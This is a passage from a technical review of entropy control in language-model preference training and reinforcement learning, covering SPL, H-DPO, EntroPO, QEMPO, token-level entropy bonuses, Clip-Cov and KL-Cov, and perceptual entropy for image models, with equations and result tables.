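The version labeled SPL increased variety relative to DPO on three models. On Llama 3.1 8B it lowered both variety and quality, and the quality score ended almost a full point below that of the untrained model. Pan and colleagues attribute this failure to separating entropy from cross-entropy, arguing that the two need the joint constraint that the KL penalty provides. But QEMPO-KL's loss also separates them, and at a ratio of 1.4 it produced more variety than DPO on all four models, so the choice of α is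 a more plausible cause. At that ratio, quality was lower than DPO's on both Llama models and slightly higher on both Qwen models, so the effect of extra entropy on quality seems to depend on the model.

### Disagreement, error and the choice of a middle value

Entropy depends only on how probability is spread, so a bonus for it can't favour good answers over bad ones. Suppose 80% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour the first answer. The other 20% might reflect a real preference among a fifth of the population, or everyone might prefer the first answer and those labels might be mistakes. SPL trains the same model in both cases because the labels are the same. With α = 1 and a neutral reference model, the trained model gives the second answer 20% of the time, which represents the minority fairly in the first case but reproduces the annotators' mistakes in the second. SPL also preserves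 any bias that the raters share, such as a taste for familiar text.

Errors of this kind could be common. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters of HH-RLHF and say that researchers think much of it is random noise. If 37% is the chance that two raters disagree about a pair, and all pairs are equally contentious, raters typically split about 75 to 25. A model that represented them proportionally would then give the less popular answer about a quarter of the time. With α = 0.1, the odds against that answer are about 77,000 to 1. If the disagreement is only noise, such a low α helps the user, because it works like a majority vote and removes most individual mistakes.

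Slocum and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why quality fell at high α in their experiments. They found that SPL worked best with α between β, where the outputs lack variety, and 1, where representation is proportional but quality has started to decline. A middle value gives less popular answers more probability than DPO does and still suppresses many errors, but no single α can both preserve legitimate disagreement and remove mistakes when the labels don't distinguish them.

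The right compromise depends on how much of the disagreement is noise, which researchers dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as vague tasks or different tastes in style. If that holds for HH-RLHF, a majority vote discards much real information. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. They add that such failures are common for judgements about values, where proportional representation seems most attractive.

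The same α also applies to every prompt, creative or mathematical, and one drawback is the lower first-attempt accuracy in mathematics. The effect is more worrying for harmful requests. If 95% of raters prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer and the reference model is neutral, the optimal policy favours refusal by about 6 trillion to 1 at α = 0.1 and about 2.5 million to 1 at α = 0.2. At α = 1, it gives the dangerous answer one time in twenty. Slocum and colleagues did not measure refusals separately, although part of HH-RLHF is meant to teach models to refuse.

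## H-DPO and its successors: lowering, raising and constraining entropy

The SPL loss does not require an entropy ratio above 1. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) arrived at the same loss in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, first posted in November 2024. They call their method H-DPO and mostly use ratios below 1, to make a model's output sharper. Two later methods aim for higher entropy. EntroPO does so for agents that repair software over many steps, and Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization (QEMPO) combines high entropy with a minimum level of quality.

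### A curve that falls between two peaks

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reverse KL, the standard penalty in RLHF, as mode-seeking, because a model that minimises it can concentrate on one peak of the target and leave out the others. Omura and colleagues show that minimising reverse KL can fail to pick out one peak. They built a target from two equally weighted bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8, then fitted a single bell curve to it by minimising reverse KL. When the two peaks were 4 units apart, the best fit stretched across both and put probability in the valley between them. A language model that spread its probability this way would often write text that is improbable under the reference model.

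The reason is a trade-off between two penalties. A curve that matches one peak exactly still has a reverse KL of about log 2, or 0.69, because the target has only half its probability there. A curve stretched over both peaks avoids that penalty but is penalized for the probability it places in the valley between them. This second penalty is small when the peaks are close together, because the valley is shallow. With the peaks 6 units apart, minimizing reverse KL did fit the curve to a single peak, but it was the wider and lower one.

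Omura and colleagues therefore multiply the entropy by a coefficient α:

D_α = −α · H(π) + H(π, π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · H(π)

When α is below 1, the last term penalises broad curves. Doubling a bell curve's standard deviation adds 0.69 nats of entropy, so the stretched curve soon has the higher loss. With the peaks 4 units apart, α = 0.6 moved the fit onto a single peak. At 5 units, α = 0.8 was enough, and at 6 units, a lower α moved the fit from the wider peak to the taller one. The fitted curve also becomes narrower than the peak it fits. If the peaks are far apart, its standard deviation is √α times that of the peak, or 77% at α = 0.6.

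This example depends on a model too simple for its target, since one bell curve can't have two peaks. A language model can have many, and one flexible enough to copy the reference model exactly would reach a KL of zero without putting extra probability in any valley. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives nearly the opposite result from the same kind of limitation. If no reachable model matches the target and β is small, a model with even a slightly larger share of valid answers is favoured over one closer to the base model, so training tends towards models that repeat a few valid answers. A limited model can therefore spread its probability too widely or too narrowly. The bell curves involve no reward, so they can't show which error is more likely in preference training.

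### H-DPO in practice

In the full objective, the weight on entropy is αβ and the weight on cross-entropy is β, so α in H-DPO is the entropy ratio itself. The DPO loss changes in one place, where αβ replaces β in front of the trained model's log-probabilities:

−log σ( αβ · log( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − β · log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

At the optimum, the reference probability is raised to the power 1/α. When α is 0.8, a reference model's preference of 15 to 1 between two equally good answers becomes about 30 to 1. The emphasis early in training is also the reverse of SPL's, because pairs in which annotators chose the more probable answer start with the higher loss.

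Omura and colleagues see sharper output as a benefit. Developers often sample from a trained model at a temperature of around 0.6 because it performs better, but sharpening the output after training may not suit the training objective. H-DPO instead sharpens it during training.

For their main test, they trained a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on conversations on the UltraFeedback dataset, three times for each ratio, with β at 0.01. They tested the resulting models on school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). The table gives accuracy in percent with standard errors. The last column gives the entropy of answers sampled at temperature 1, divided by their length.

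| Entropy ratio | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.40 ± 1.76 | 28.77 ± 0.45 | 31.83 ± 0.17 | 59.63 ± 0.72 | 1.323 |
| 0.95 | 27.77 ± 1.39 | 30.70 ± 0.39 | 32.37 ± 0.03 | 60.17 ± 0.34 | 1.223 |
| 0.9 | 28.83 ± 2.32 | 29.63 ± 0.45 | 32.30 ± 0.17 | 60.93 ± 0.50 | 1.113 |
| 0.8 | 28.66 ± 1.23 | 27.77 ± 0.67 | 31.93 ± 0.19 | 59.90 ± 0.59 | 0.977 |

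The coefficient clearly controls entropy, which rose to 1.718 at a ratio of 1.2, and measures of wording moved in the same direction. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. The largest gain, 2.4 points on GSM8K at a ratio of 0.9, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. The gains on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro at 0.95 are more convincing, at about three times their standard errors, but each setting had three runs and the ratio was chosen from several.

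Omura and colleagues measured these accuracies at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where a model almost always picks the most likely next token. Changing the ratio does not change how the optimal policy ranks whole answers by probability, so there is little theoretical reason to expect better answers at such temperatures. If the gains are real, they may come from the different weighting of pairs during training.

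The team also ran DPO with β at 0.009 to test whether a lower β would work as well as H-DPO. This gives entropy the same weight as H-DPO at a ratio of 0.9, but also weakens the constraint to stay close to the reference model. It brought no clear gain on any test, and the HumanEval score fell by 2.4 points. Oddly, this 10% change in β moved HumanEval more than any change in the ratio did, which may be partly due to chance variation between runs.

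A second experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and the HH-RLHF data. At a ratio of 0.9, IFEval rose from 22.6% to 23.7%, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro hardly changed, and HumanEval fell from 2.7% to 0.6%.

### How a sharper model can solve more problems

Omura and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, by drawing 200 answers to each problem at several temperatures. On GSM8K, models with ratios below 1 generally beat DPO, although one would expect sharper models to do worse over many attempts because their attempts are more alike. For most values of k, DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5, whereas the model with a ratio of 0.8 did best at a temperature of 1 when k was large.

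Part of the explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 produces careless slips as well as different methods. A 100-step solution succeeds 13% of the time if each step has a 98% chance of being right, and 37% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Lowering DPO's temperature removes slips but also makes the attempts more alike. A model trained to be sharper loses less accuracy as the temperature rises, so a user can sample it at a setting where the attempts still differ. On MMLU-Pro, Omura and colleagues found that models with lower ratios had less entropy than DPO at the same temperature but more at the same accuracy. They did not count distinct solutions, so the extra entropy might come from varied wording rather than different methods.

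On HumanEval, by contrast, low ratios made almost no difference at large k, and beyond 100 attempts a ratio of 1.1 did better. Omura and colleagues suggest the results differ because a programming task has many valid solutions, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct answer and needs precise reasoning. They advise training with ordinary DPO first and then varying the sampling temperature. If lower temperatures improve results, they recommend lowering the entropy ratio, and if lower temperatures make results worse, they suggest trying a ratio above 1.

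The GSM8K result does not necessarily conflict with SPL's gain at a ratio of 1.1, which appeared only on hard problems. Omura and colleagues averaged over problems of all kinds and compared the ratios across a range of temperatures.

### Training for certainty alone

Other researchers have trained models solely to lower their entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) traces this work to a chance finding that optimising entropy alone could improve reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models only for certainty, without an answer key, and scores rose on five mathematics and science tests across several model families. The largest gains need a cautious reading because they came from mathematics models that at first scored near zero for failing to follow instructions.

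Sharpening moves probability to a model's most common answer, much like a majority vote. This can help without any new information if the most common answer is right more often than the rarer ones. It does harm when the common answer is wrong, because the model then gives that answer more often. *Semantic Voting* (2025) reports that results vary between models and tasks, and cites work in which the method failed on tasks unlike the pretraining data or made a model so overconfident that its performance collapsed. The case for low entropy is therefore strongest on tasks that, unlike writing jokes or stories, have one correct answer, and where the model already tends towards that answer.

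### EntroPO: more entropy for coding agents

Repeated attempts are useful in software repair because the first idea is often wrong and a fix can be checked with tests. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed EntroPO for this setting in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*. An agent reads a bug report, then searches files, edits code and runs commands for up to 200 steps. A trajectory is the full record of its actions and their results. In each preference pair, the chosen trajectory passes the project's tests and the rejected one fails them.

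Yu and colleagues' objective subtracts a KL penalty with weight γ = 0.1 and adds an entropy bonus with weight λ = 0.01. The KL penalty already includes an entropy term with weight γ, so the total weight on entropy is ζ = γ + λ = 0.11, and the entropy ratio ζ/γ is 1.1. The loss has the same form as SPL's, with the log-probabilities of the agent's actions summed over all its turns. Command outputs drop out of the loss because Yu and colleagues assume that a given command in a given state always produces the same output.

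They explain the effect by comparing each trajectory's probability at the optimum with its probability under the reference model:

log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) / ζ − (1 − γ/ζ) · log π_ref(y) − log Z

Under DPO, γ equals ζ and the middle term vanishes. EntroPO, like SPL, gives the rarer of two correct trajectories a larger boost. At a ratio of 1.1, the correction is small for short answers, reducing odds of 15 to 1 to about 12 to 1. It grows with length because long texts differ more in log-probability. If two trajectories differ by 50 in log-probability, the correction cuts the odds between them by a factor of about 94, but the likelier one remains far more probable.

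Yu and colleagues say that this promotes variety specifically among correct solutions. But the middle term depends only on how rare a trajectory is, so it boosts rare failures as much as rare successes. Only the reward favors the successes, and the higher entropy weight slightly weakens its effect. A reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a success over a failure by about 22,000 when ζ is 0.10 and by about 8,900 when ζ is 0.11.

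The team tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. All four first learned to use the tools by imitating a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of bugs the 30B model fixed when trained with EntroPO's better variant. This variant learns from single trajectories labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The pair-based variant scored within about 2 points of it throughout.

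| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air 106B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

These gains combine the effects of preference training, the entropy bonus and repeated attempts. To isolate the bonus, Yu and colleagues trained the 30B model with earlier multi-turn versions of the same two losses, which have an entropy ratio of 1. EntroPO performed better even with one attempt, and its lead grew as attempts increased to 16, but they show this only as curves. The average cosine similarity between attempts at the same problem was 0.864 for the pair-based variant and 0.913 for its counterpart without the bonus. For the variant that learns from single trajectories, raising the counterpart's sampling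 temperature did not close the performance gap, and results got worse above a temperature of 0.9.

To choose among the sixteen attempts, Yu and colleagues first discard those that are unfinished, fail regression tests or are rated very unlikely to succeed by a trained verifier. Of the remaining attempts, they take the longest on SWE-bench Verified and the shortest on SWE-bench Lite, a related test whose fault descriptions are less reliable. On Lite, choosing the shortest gave 49.2%, against 47.1% for a random choice. The team based these opposite rules partly on what they observed on the same benchmarks, so the best-of-16 figures may be somewhat optimistic for other software.

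### QEMPO: a floor under quality

Pan and colleagues start from a different question, namely how varied a model can be without becoming worse than an RLHF model. QEMPO maximises entropy on the condition that average reward stays at or above R, the average reward of the RLHF optimum. The solution is

π(y | x) = exp( λ · r(x, y) ) / Z(x),

where λ is just large enough to meet the floor. This is SPL's optimum with α = 1/λ and β = 0. The reference model has disappeared, so two equally good answers become equally likely even if the reference model preferred one of them by 15 to 1. The RLHF optimum itself meets the floor, so the solution must have at least as much entropy.

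QEMPO-KL, the variant that amounts to SPL with a ratio of 1.4, adds a second condition that the model's KL distance from the reference model may not exceed that of the RLHF optimum. Only the RLHF optimum can meet both conditions exactly, because any model that met them would score at least as well on the RLHF objective, and no other model does. QEMPO-KL can therefore gain entropy only by violating one of these conditions, which happens in practice because Pan and colleagues choose the weights by hand.

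They choose λ by hand for QEMPO too. Its loss for preference pairs is

−log σ( (1/λ) · ( log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) ) ),

with 1/λ set to 0.004. This saves memory, since training no longer needs the reference model, but no step checks whether average reward has stayed above R. The floor shapes the derivation, and whether quality actually holds up is a matter for experiment.

On MT-Bench, QEMPO scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than DPO for variety on all four models. Its quality score, out of ten, was higher by 0.24 and 0.14 on the two small models. On the two larger ones it was higher by 0.02 and 0.04, which is within the variation between runs. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, Pan and colleagues tried values of 1/λ from 0.001 to 0.01. Variety generally increased with 1/λ, while quality was highest at 0.004 and never fell below DPO's.

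Training on the model's own fresh answers was less stable. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on mathematics problems, entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply. Many such algorithms instead lower entropy during training, as Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. In Pan and colleagues' setup, when an answer earned no reward, the model could still reduce its loss by becoming more random. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the same fault in a controlled simulation, where the total probability of wrong outputs grew steadily with the weight of a general entropy bonus.

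Pan and colleagues stabilised training by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. Their sample code is stricter and applies the term only if every answer in a group is correct. Accuracy on the first attempt was about the same as with RLHF, but with more attempts both QEMPO versions did better than RLHF, especially on harder problems. This is slightly surprising, because under the stricter rule the problems the model sometimes gets wrong contribute no entropy bonus.

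The minimum can also apply to entropy instead of reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, which was estimated from 1,000 prompts. The resulting model was more accurate on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, than a model trained without the bonus. Although entropy minimisation can improve reasoning, reasoning can also improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

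### Opposite settings for the same purpose

H-DPO and EntroPO both aim to solve more problems over many attempts, but they use opposite settings for training and sampling. For H-DPO, Omura and colleagues got their best results on GSM8K by training at an entropy ratio of 0.8 and sampling at a temperature of 1. For EntroPO, Yu and colleagues trained at a ratio of 1.1 and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with top-k and top-p filters to remove unlikely tokens. The difference in tasks may explain this. A single malformed command can make a software agent fail, so it benefits from cautious sampling, but it also needs varied attempts, because trying the same mistaken repair sixteen times is no better than trying it once. The entropy ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how varied a model's outputs will be in use.

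The methods also have different drawbacks. H-DPO makes slips less likely in each answer, but it also makes rare, equally good answers less likely and strengthens any preference for familiar text that the reference model already has. EntroPO reduces repetition in a search, but it relies on tests to label the training data and pick a winner, and open-ended conversation has no such tests. QEMPO in theory protects average reward, but it gives up the tie to the reference model, which might have preserved good habits that the reward doesn't measure. A floor on average reward also allows rare failures. If 99% of answers earn a reward of 1.05 and 1% earn −3, the average is about 1.01, which satisfies a floor of 1.

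## Entropy bonuses on each token during reinforcement learning

SPL and related methods weight the entropy of whole answers, mostly through a loss on preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it has just written, developers usually apply the entropy bonus to each token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, estimates how much better or worse than expected each token turned out, and shifts probability towards the better tokens in small steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works the same way but makes the estimate by comparing several answers to one prompt.

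Researchers call this estimate the advantage. In GRPO, it is an answer's reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same value. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each token of a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each token of a wrong one has −0.58. An entropy bonus adds one term to the loss:

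loss = L − c · H̄

Here L is the PPO or GRPO loss, H̄ is the token entropy averaged over all positions in the sampled answers, and c is a coefficient the developer chooses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests such a bonus with c = 0.001.

The bonus applies to tokens because reinforcement learning treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Token entropy is also easy to compute exactly, because the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, whereas the entropy of whole answers has to be estimated from samples.

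The two kinds of bonus can favour different behaviour. In the earlier example, the model names an animal in two tokens, with 51 possible words after "red" and two after "blue". Whole-answer entropy is highest when all 53 animals are equally likely, which means saying "red" 96% of the time. The usual token bonus flattens each position separately and does not reward an early choice for leading to more options. On its own, it would push the first token towards an even split, so each "blue" animal would appear 25% of the time and each "red" one about 1%.

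### The same bonus for a synonym and for gibberish

Suppose that only one token fits at some position and the model gives it all the probability. Moving 1% of that probability onto 100,000 junk tokens, in equal shares, raises the token entropy from zero to

−0.99 · log 0.99 − 0.01 · log( 0.01 / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.17 nats.

A 96/4 split between two good words also has an entropy of about 0.17 nats, so both changes receive the same bonus. The split is harmless, but if the model gives 1% to junk at every position of a 200-token answer, the chance of at least one junk token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An entropy of 0.17 nats is nearly half the average token entropy that one model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* had before training, which was 0.37 nats.

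The reward works against this, and in theory it should easily outweigh the bonus when c is small. If a junk token's advantage is 1 lower than the right token's, the best trade-off at that position gives each junk token e^(−1/c) times the probability of the right one. With c at 0.01, even 100,000 junk tokens together have almost no probability. But a long answer can often recover from one stray token, so the average gap in advantage may be much smaller. If it is 0.1, the same 100,000 tokens together become 4.5 times as likely as the right one at the same c. When every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward does not counter the bonus at all.

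*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) addresses the problem by computing entropy over a smaller set of tokens. Excluding more tokens makes the bonus distort the model less, but may also exclude useful alternatives. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* describes a similar effect in robot control. A quadcopter near the edge of instability has a narrow range of workable actions, and a wrong one can lead to states it can't recover from. All actions in those states are about equally bad, so a controller can collect entropy rewards in the short term by choosing among them at random.

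### Why token entropy collapses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus, and by default without a KL penalty, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Entropy fell sharply at first and then sank towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

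Their explanation rests on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. To a first approximation, one training step changes the entropy at a position by

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π, A ),

where η is the step size and A the advantage. This version holds for an algorithm called natural policy gradient, while ordinary policy gradient has A multiplied by the token's probability. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and only the likelier one leads to a correct answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is then about 0.2, so entropy falls. If only the rarer token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is −0.2 and entropy rises.

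A capable model usually gives more probability to tokens that turn out well, so the covariance is mostly positive. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and treated whole answers as actions, the covariance stayed positive throughout and followed nearly the same curve as the fall in entropy. It was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, add a second cause of entropy loss that does not require informative rewards. Suppose a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time, and random variation in the sampled answers is equally likely to move that share to 95% or 85%. The average share stays at 90%, but average entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.311 nats because entropy is concave in the probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a concavity condition, repeated training on a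 model's own samples lowers expected entropy in this way even if every answer earns the same reward. Expected entropy can rise after a single step, but its long-run trend is downward. This holds even when every answer earns −1, although one would expect penalising the most common answers to spread probability out.

Cui and colleagues also found that one curve fitted the relation between average token entropy H and accuracy R:

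R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.5 raises accuracy by 1.07a, and lowering it from 0.5 to zero raises accuracy by another 0.65a, bringing it to its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model "trades" entropy for reward, and that exhausting its entropy limits further progress.

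The prediction is impressive, but it doesn't establish that low entropy causes the plateau. Two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off can be related by a smooth curve even if a third process drives both. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting findings and questions whether a direct causal link exists. Cui and colleagues themselves note that researchers using other models or data have seen different patterns.

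### The trouble with a fixed coefficient

Cui and colleagues tested an entropy bonus with four coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with the alternatives. A KL penalty towards the reference model also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy. These results suggest that lost entropy is not the only limit on accuracy.

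*DiPO* (2026) reports the same narrow range for Qwen3-8B-Base. An entropy bonus with c = 0.001 raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 53.9%, while c = 0.01 lowered it to 46.0%. The right value also depends on the data. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs with a coefficient of 0.001 that differed only in their data. Entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other.

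The bonus has been used for longer in robotics and games, where training often starts from nearly random behaviour. A pretrained language model already starts with low entropy, as *EntroPIC* (2025) points out, so a weak bonus preserves little exploration and a strong one damages what the model has learned. *EntroPIC* instead steers entropy towards a target with proportional-integral control, an engineering method that responds to both the current and the accumulated error. The Skywork developers adjust the coefficient during training to keep entropy above a minimum, and *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) also proposes an adaptive coefficient.

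*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* found that constant and adaptive entropy coefficients gave similar test scores. With the constant coefficient, however, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and the model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning that did not improve accuracy.

In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang investigates an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on a mathematics test after training with an entropy bonus and no reward for correct answers. Other researchers have improved models' reasoning by training only for lower entropy. Since raising and lowering entropy have both helped, the benefit may come from something the two methods share, such as better formatting of the final answer.

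### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' own remedies target the few tokens that do most to reduce entropy. For each token in a batch, they compute

Cov(y) = ( log π(y) − average log π ) · ( A(y) − average A ).

At the first training step of Qwen2.5 7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov removes 2 in every 10,000 tokens from the update, chosen at random from those with covariances between 1 and 5. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest covariances, 0.2% of the total for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model, and penalises any change in their probability since the answers were sampled.

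A high value can come from a likely token in a successful answer or an unlikely token in a failed one. In the 90/10 example, the likely token has a value of 0.02 and the unlikely one has a value of 1.78. When most tokens are already nearly certain, a likely token's log-probability can't be far above the average, so the most extreme values must come mainly from unlikely tokens in failed answers. Clip-Cov therefore preserves entropy largely by not penalizing some of these tokens, which protects bad mistakes as well as promising ideas that happened to fail.

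PPO's standard clipping already affects entropy. It stops pushing up a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%, since the answers were sampled. A token at 50% can rise to 60% in one round, but a token at 0.1% can only reach 0.12%. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this upper limit lowers entropy and the matching lower limit raises it. Cui and colleagues therefore also tested GRPO with the upper limit raised to 28%. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on seven mathematics tests and the 32B model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

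| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

By the time GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Both new methods did better than GRPO on average, with larger gains on the 32B model, and both produced longer answers. The most striking single gain was 15 points on AIME 2024. The higher upper limit achieved nearly as large a gain, but Cui and colleagues found that training with it gradually became unstable and accuracy then declined.

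Later tests were less favourable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the best average over five tests among 3B models, at 27.75%, and KL-Cov had the best among 7B models, at 35.72%. The ranking changed with model size and measure, and methods with higher entropy did not consistently rank higher. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

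The 7B Clip-Cov run eventually collapsed, and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and did not recover. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer in a group fails, the rewards no longer differ, so GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. Clip-Cov also rarely had any tokens to remove during the collapse.

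*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more successful run, in which a model learned to act as an agent. After earlier attempts to control entropy had failed, Clip-Cov with Cui and colleagues' settings let it fall slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the estimate of entropy change behind Cui and colleagues' method rests on an unreasonable assumption that states are equivalent. It adds that a hard cutoff ignores differences among the selected tokens and can hold back those useful for exploration.

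All of these language-model results come from training on checkable answers. In RLHF, a reward model scores each answer on a continuous scale, so answers rarely tie and the entropy bonus is rarely the only training signal. The KL penalty also discourages junk tokens, because the reference model gives them very little probability. A coefficient that fails on mathematics might therefore work in a chatbot. But even a good coefficient won't increase variety if token entropy is the wrong measure of it, and the clearest example comes from image models trained on human preferences.

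### Constant entropy and increasingly similar images

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step the network predicts where the image should move next, and the sampler then adds a little fresh noise. A schedule fixed in advance sets the amount of noise, so the entropy of a step depends only on the schedule and on the number d of values that describe the image:

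H_t = (d/2) · ( 1 + log( 2π · σ_t² · Δt ) )

Here σ_t² · Δt is the variance of the added noise. No parameter of the network appears in the formula, so training can't change this entropy. Suppose a network generates a single number, which just before the last step is −10 half the time and +10 half the time, and the last step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. After training, the number is always +10 before the last step. The entropy of the last step is still 1.42 nats, even though the network no longer produces the outcome around −10.

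Diversity disappears because each round of training moves probability from images with low advantages to those with high ones. Tan and colleagues show that the update locally moves the model toward the old distribution multiplied by e^A, where A is the image's advantage. If one kind of image keeps an advantage 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 per full update and about 22,000 after ten. An image the model never samples can't gain probability.

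Their main experiment used FLUX.dev, a text-to-image model. The reward was PickScore, a network fitted to human choices between images, so this was preference training. They then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. Ordinary GRPO training reduced the effective number of different images per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, from 5.14 to 2.82, but did not change the entropy of the steps.

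Tan and colleagues propose to measure perceptual entropy instead. They decode the partly finished image into pixels and pass it through a perceptual encoder, a network that represents what an image shows. Then they compare its features with those of the image the previous version of the model would have produced without the fresh noise. Approximately,

H_perc ≈ average of Var( features after the step | image before it ) / ( 2 · σ_t² · Δt ) + a constant.

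Perceptual entropy is high if the noise added in one step changes what the image shows, and low if it changes only the details. Perc-EC adds perceptual entropy, with weight λ, to each image's reward. Adding it as a separate loss term had made training unstable. A second method, Perc-VC, penalises the KL divergence between the distribution of the perceptual features and that of the model's internal image data.

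In the table, PickScore and ImageReward measure quality. The Vendi score uses features from DINO, an image network that was not used to train the versions shown here. Methods that use perceptual entropy take their features from PickScore.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 |
| GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 |
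| Bonus on step entropy | 0.240 | 1.362 | 2.74 |
| Bonus on perceptual entropy | 0.239 | 1.365 | 4.52 |
| KL-Cov, original form | 0.243 | 1.431 | 3.47 |
| KL-Cov with perceptual entropy | 0.243 | 1.474 | 3.42 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 6.41 |

A bonus on step entropy did not increase variety, as expected, since step entropy is constant. The same bonus on perceptual entropy recovered most of the lost variety at nearly the same quality. For KL-Cov, switching to perceptual entropy barely changed the Vendi score. With λ at 0.10, Perc-EC made images more varied than before training but lost almost half of the improvement in PickScore.

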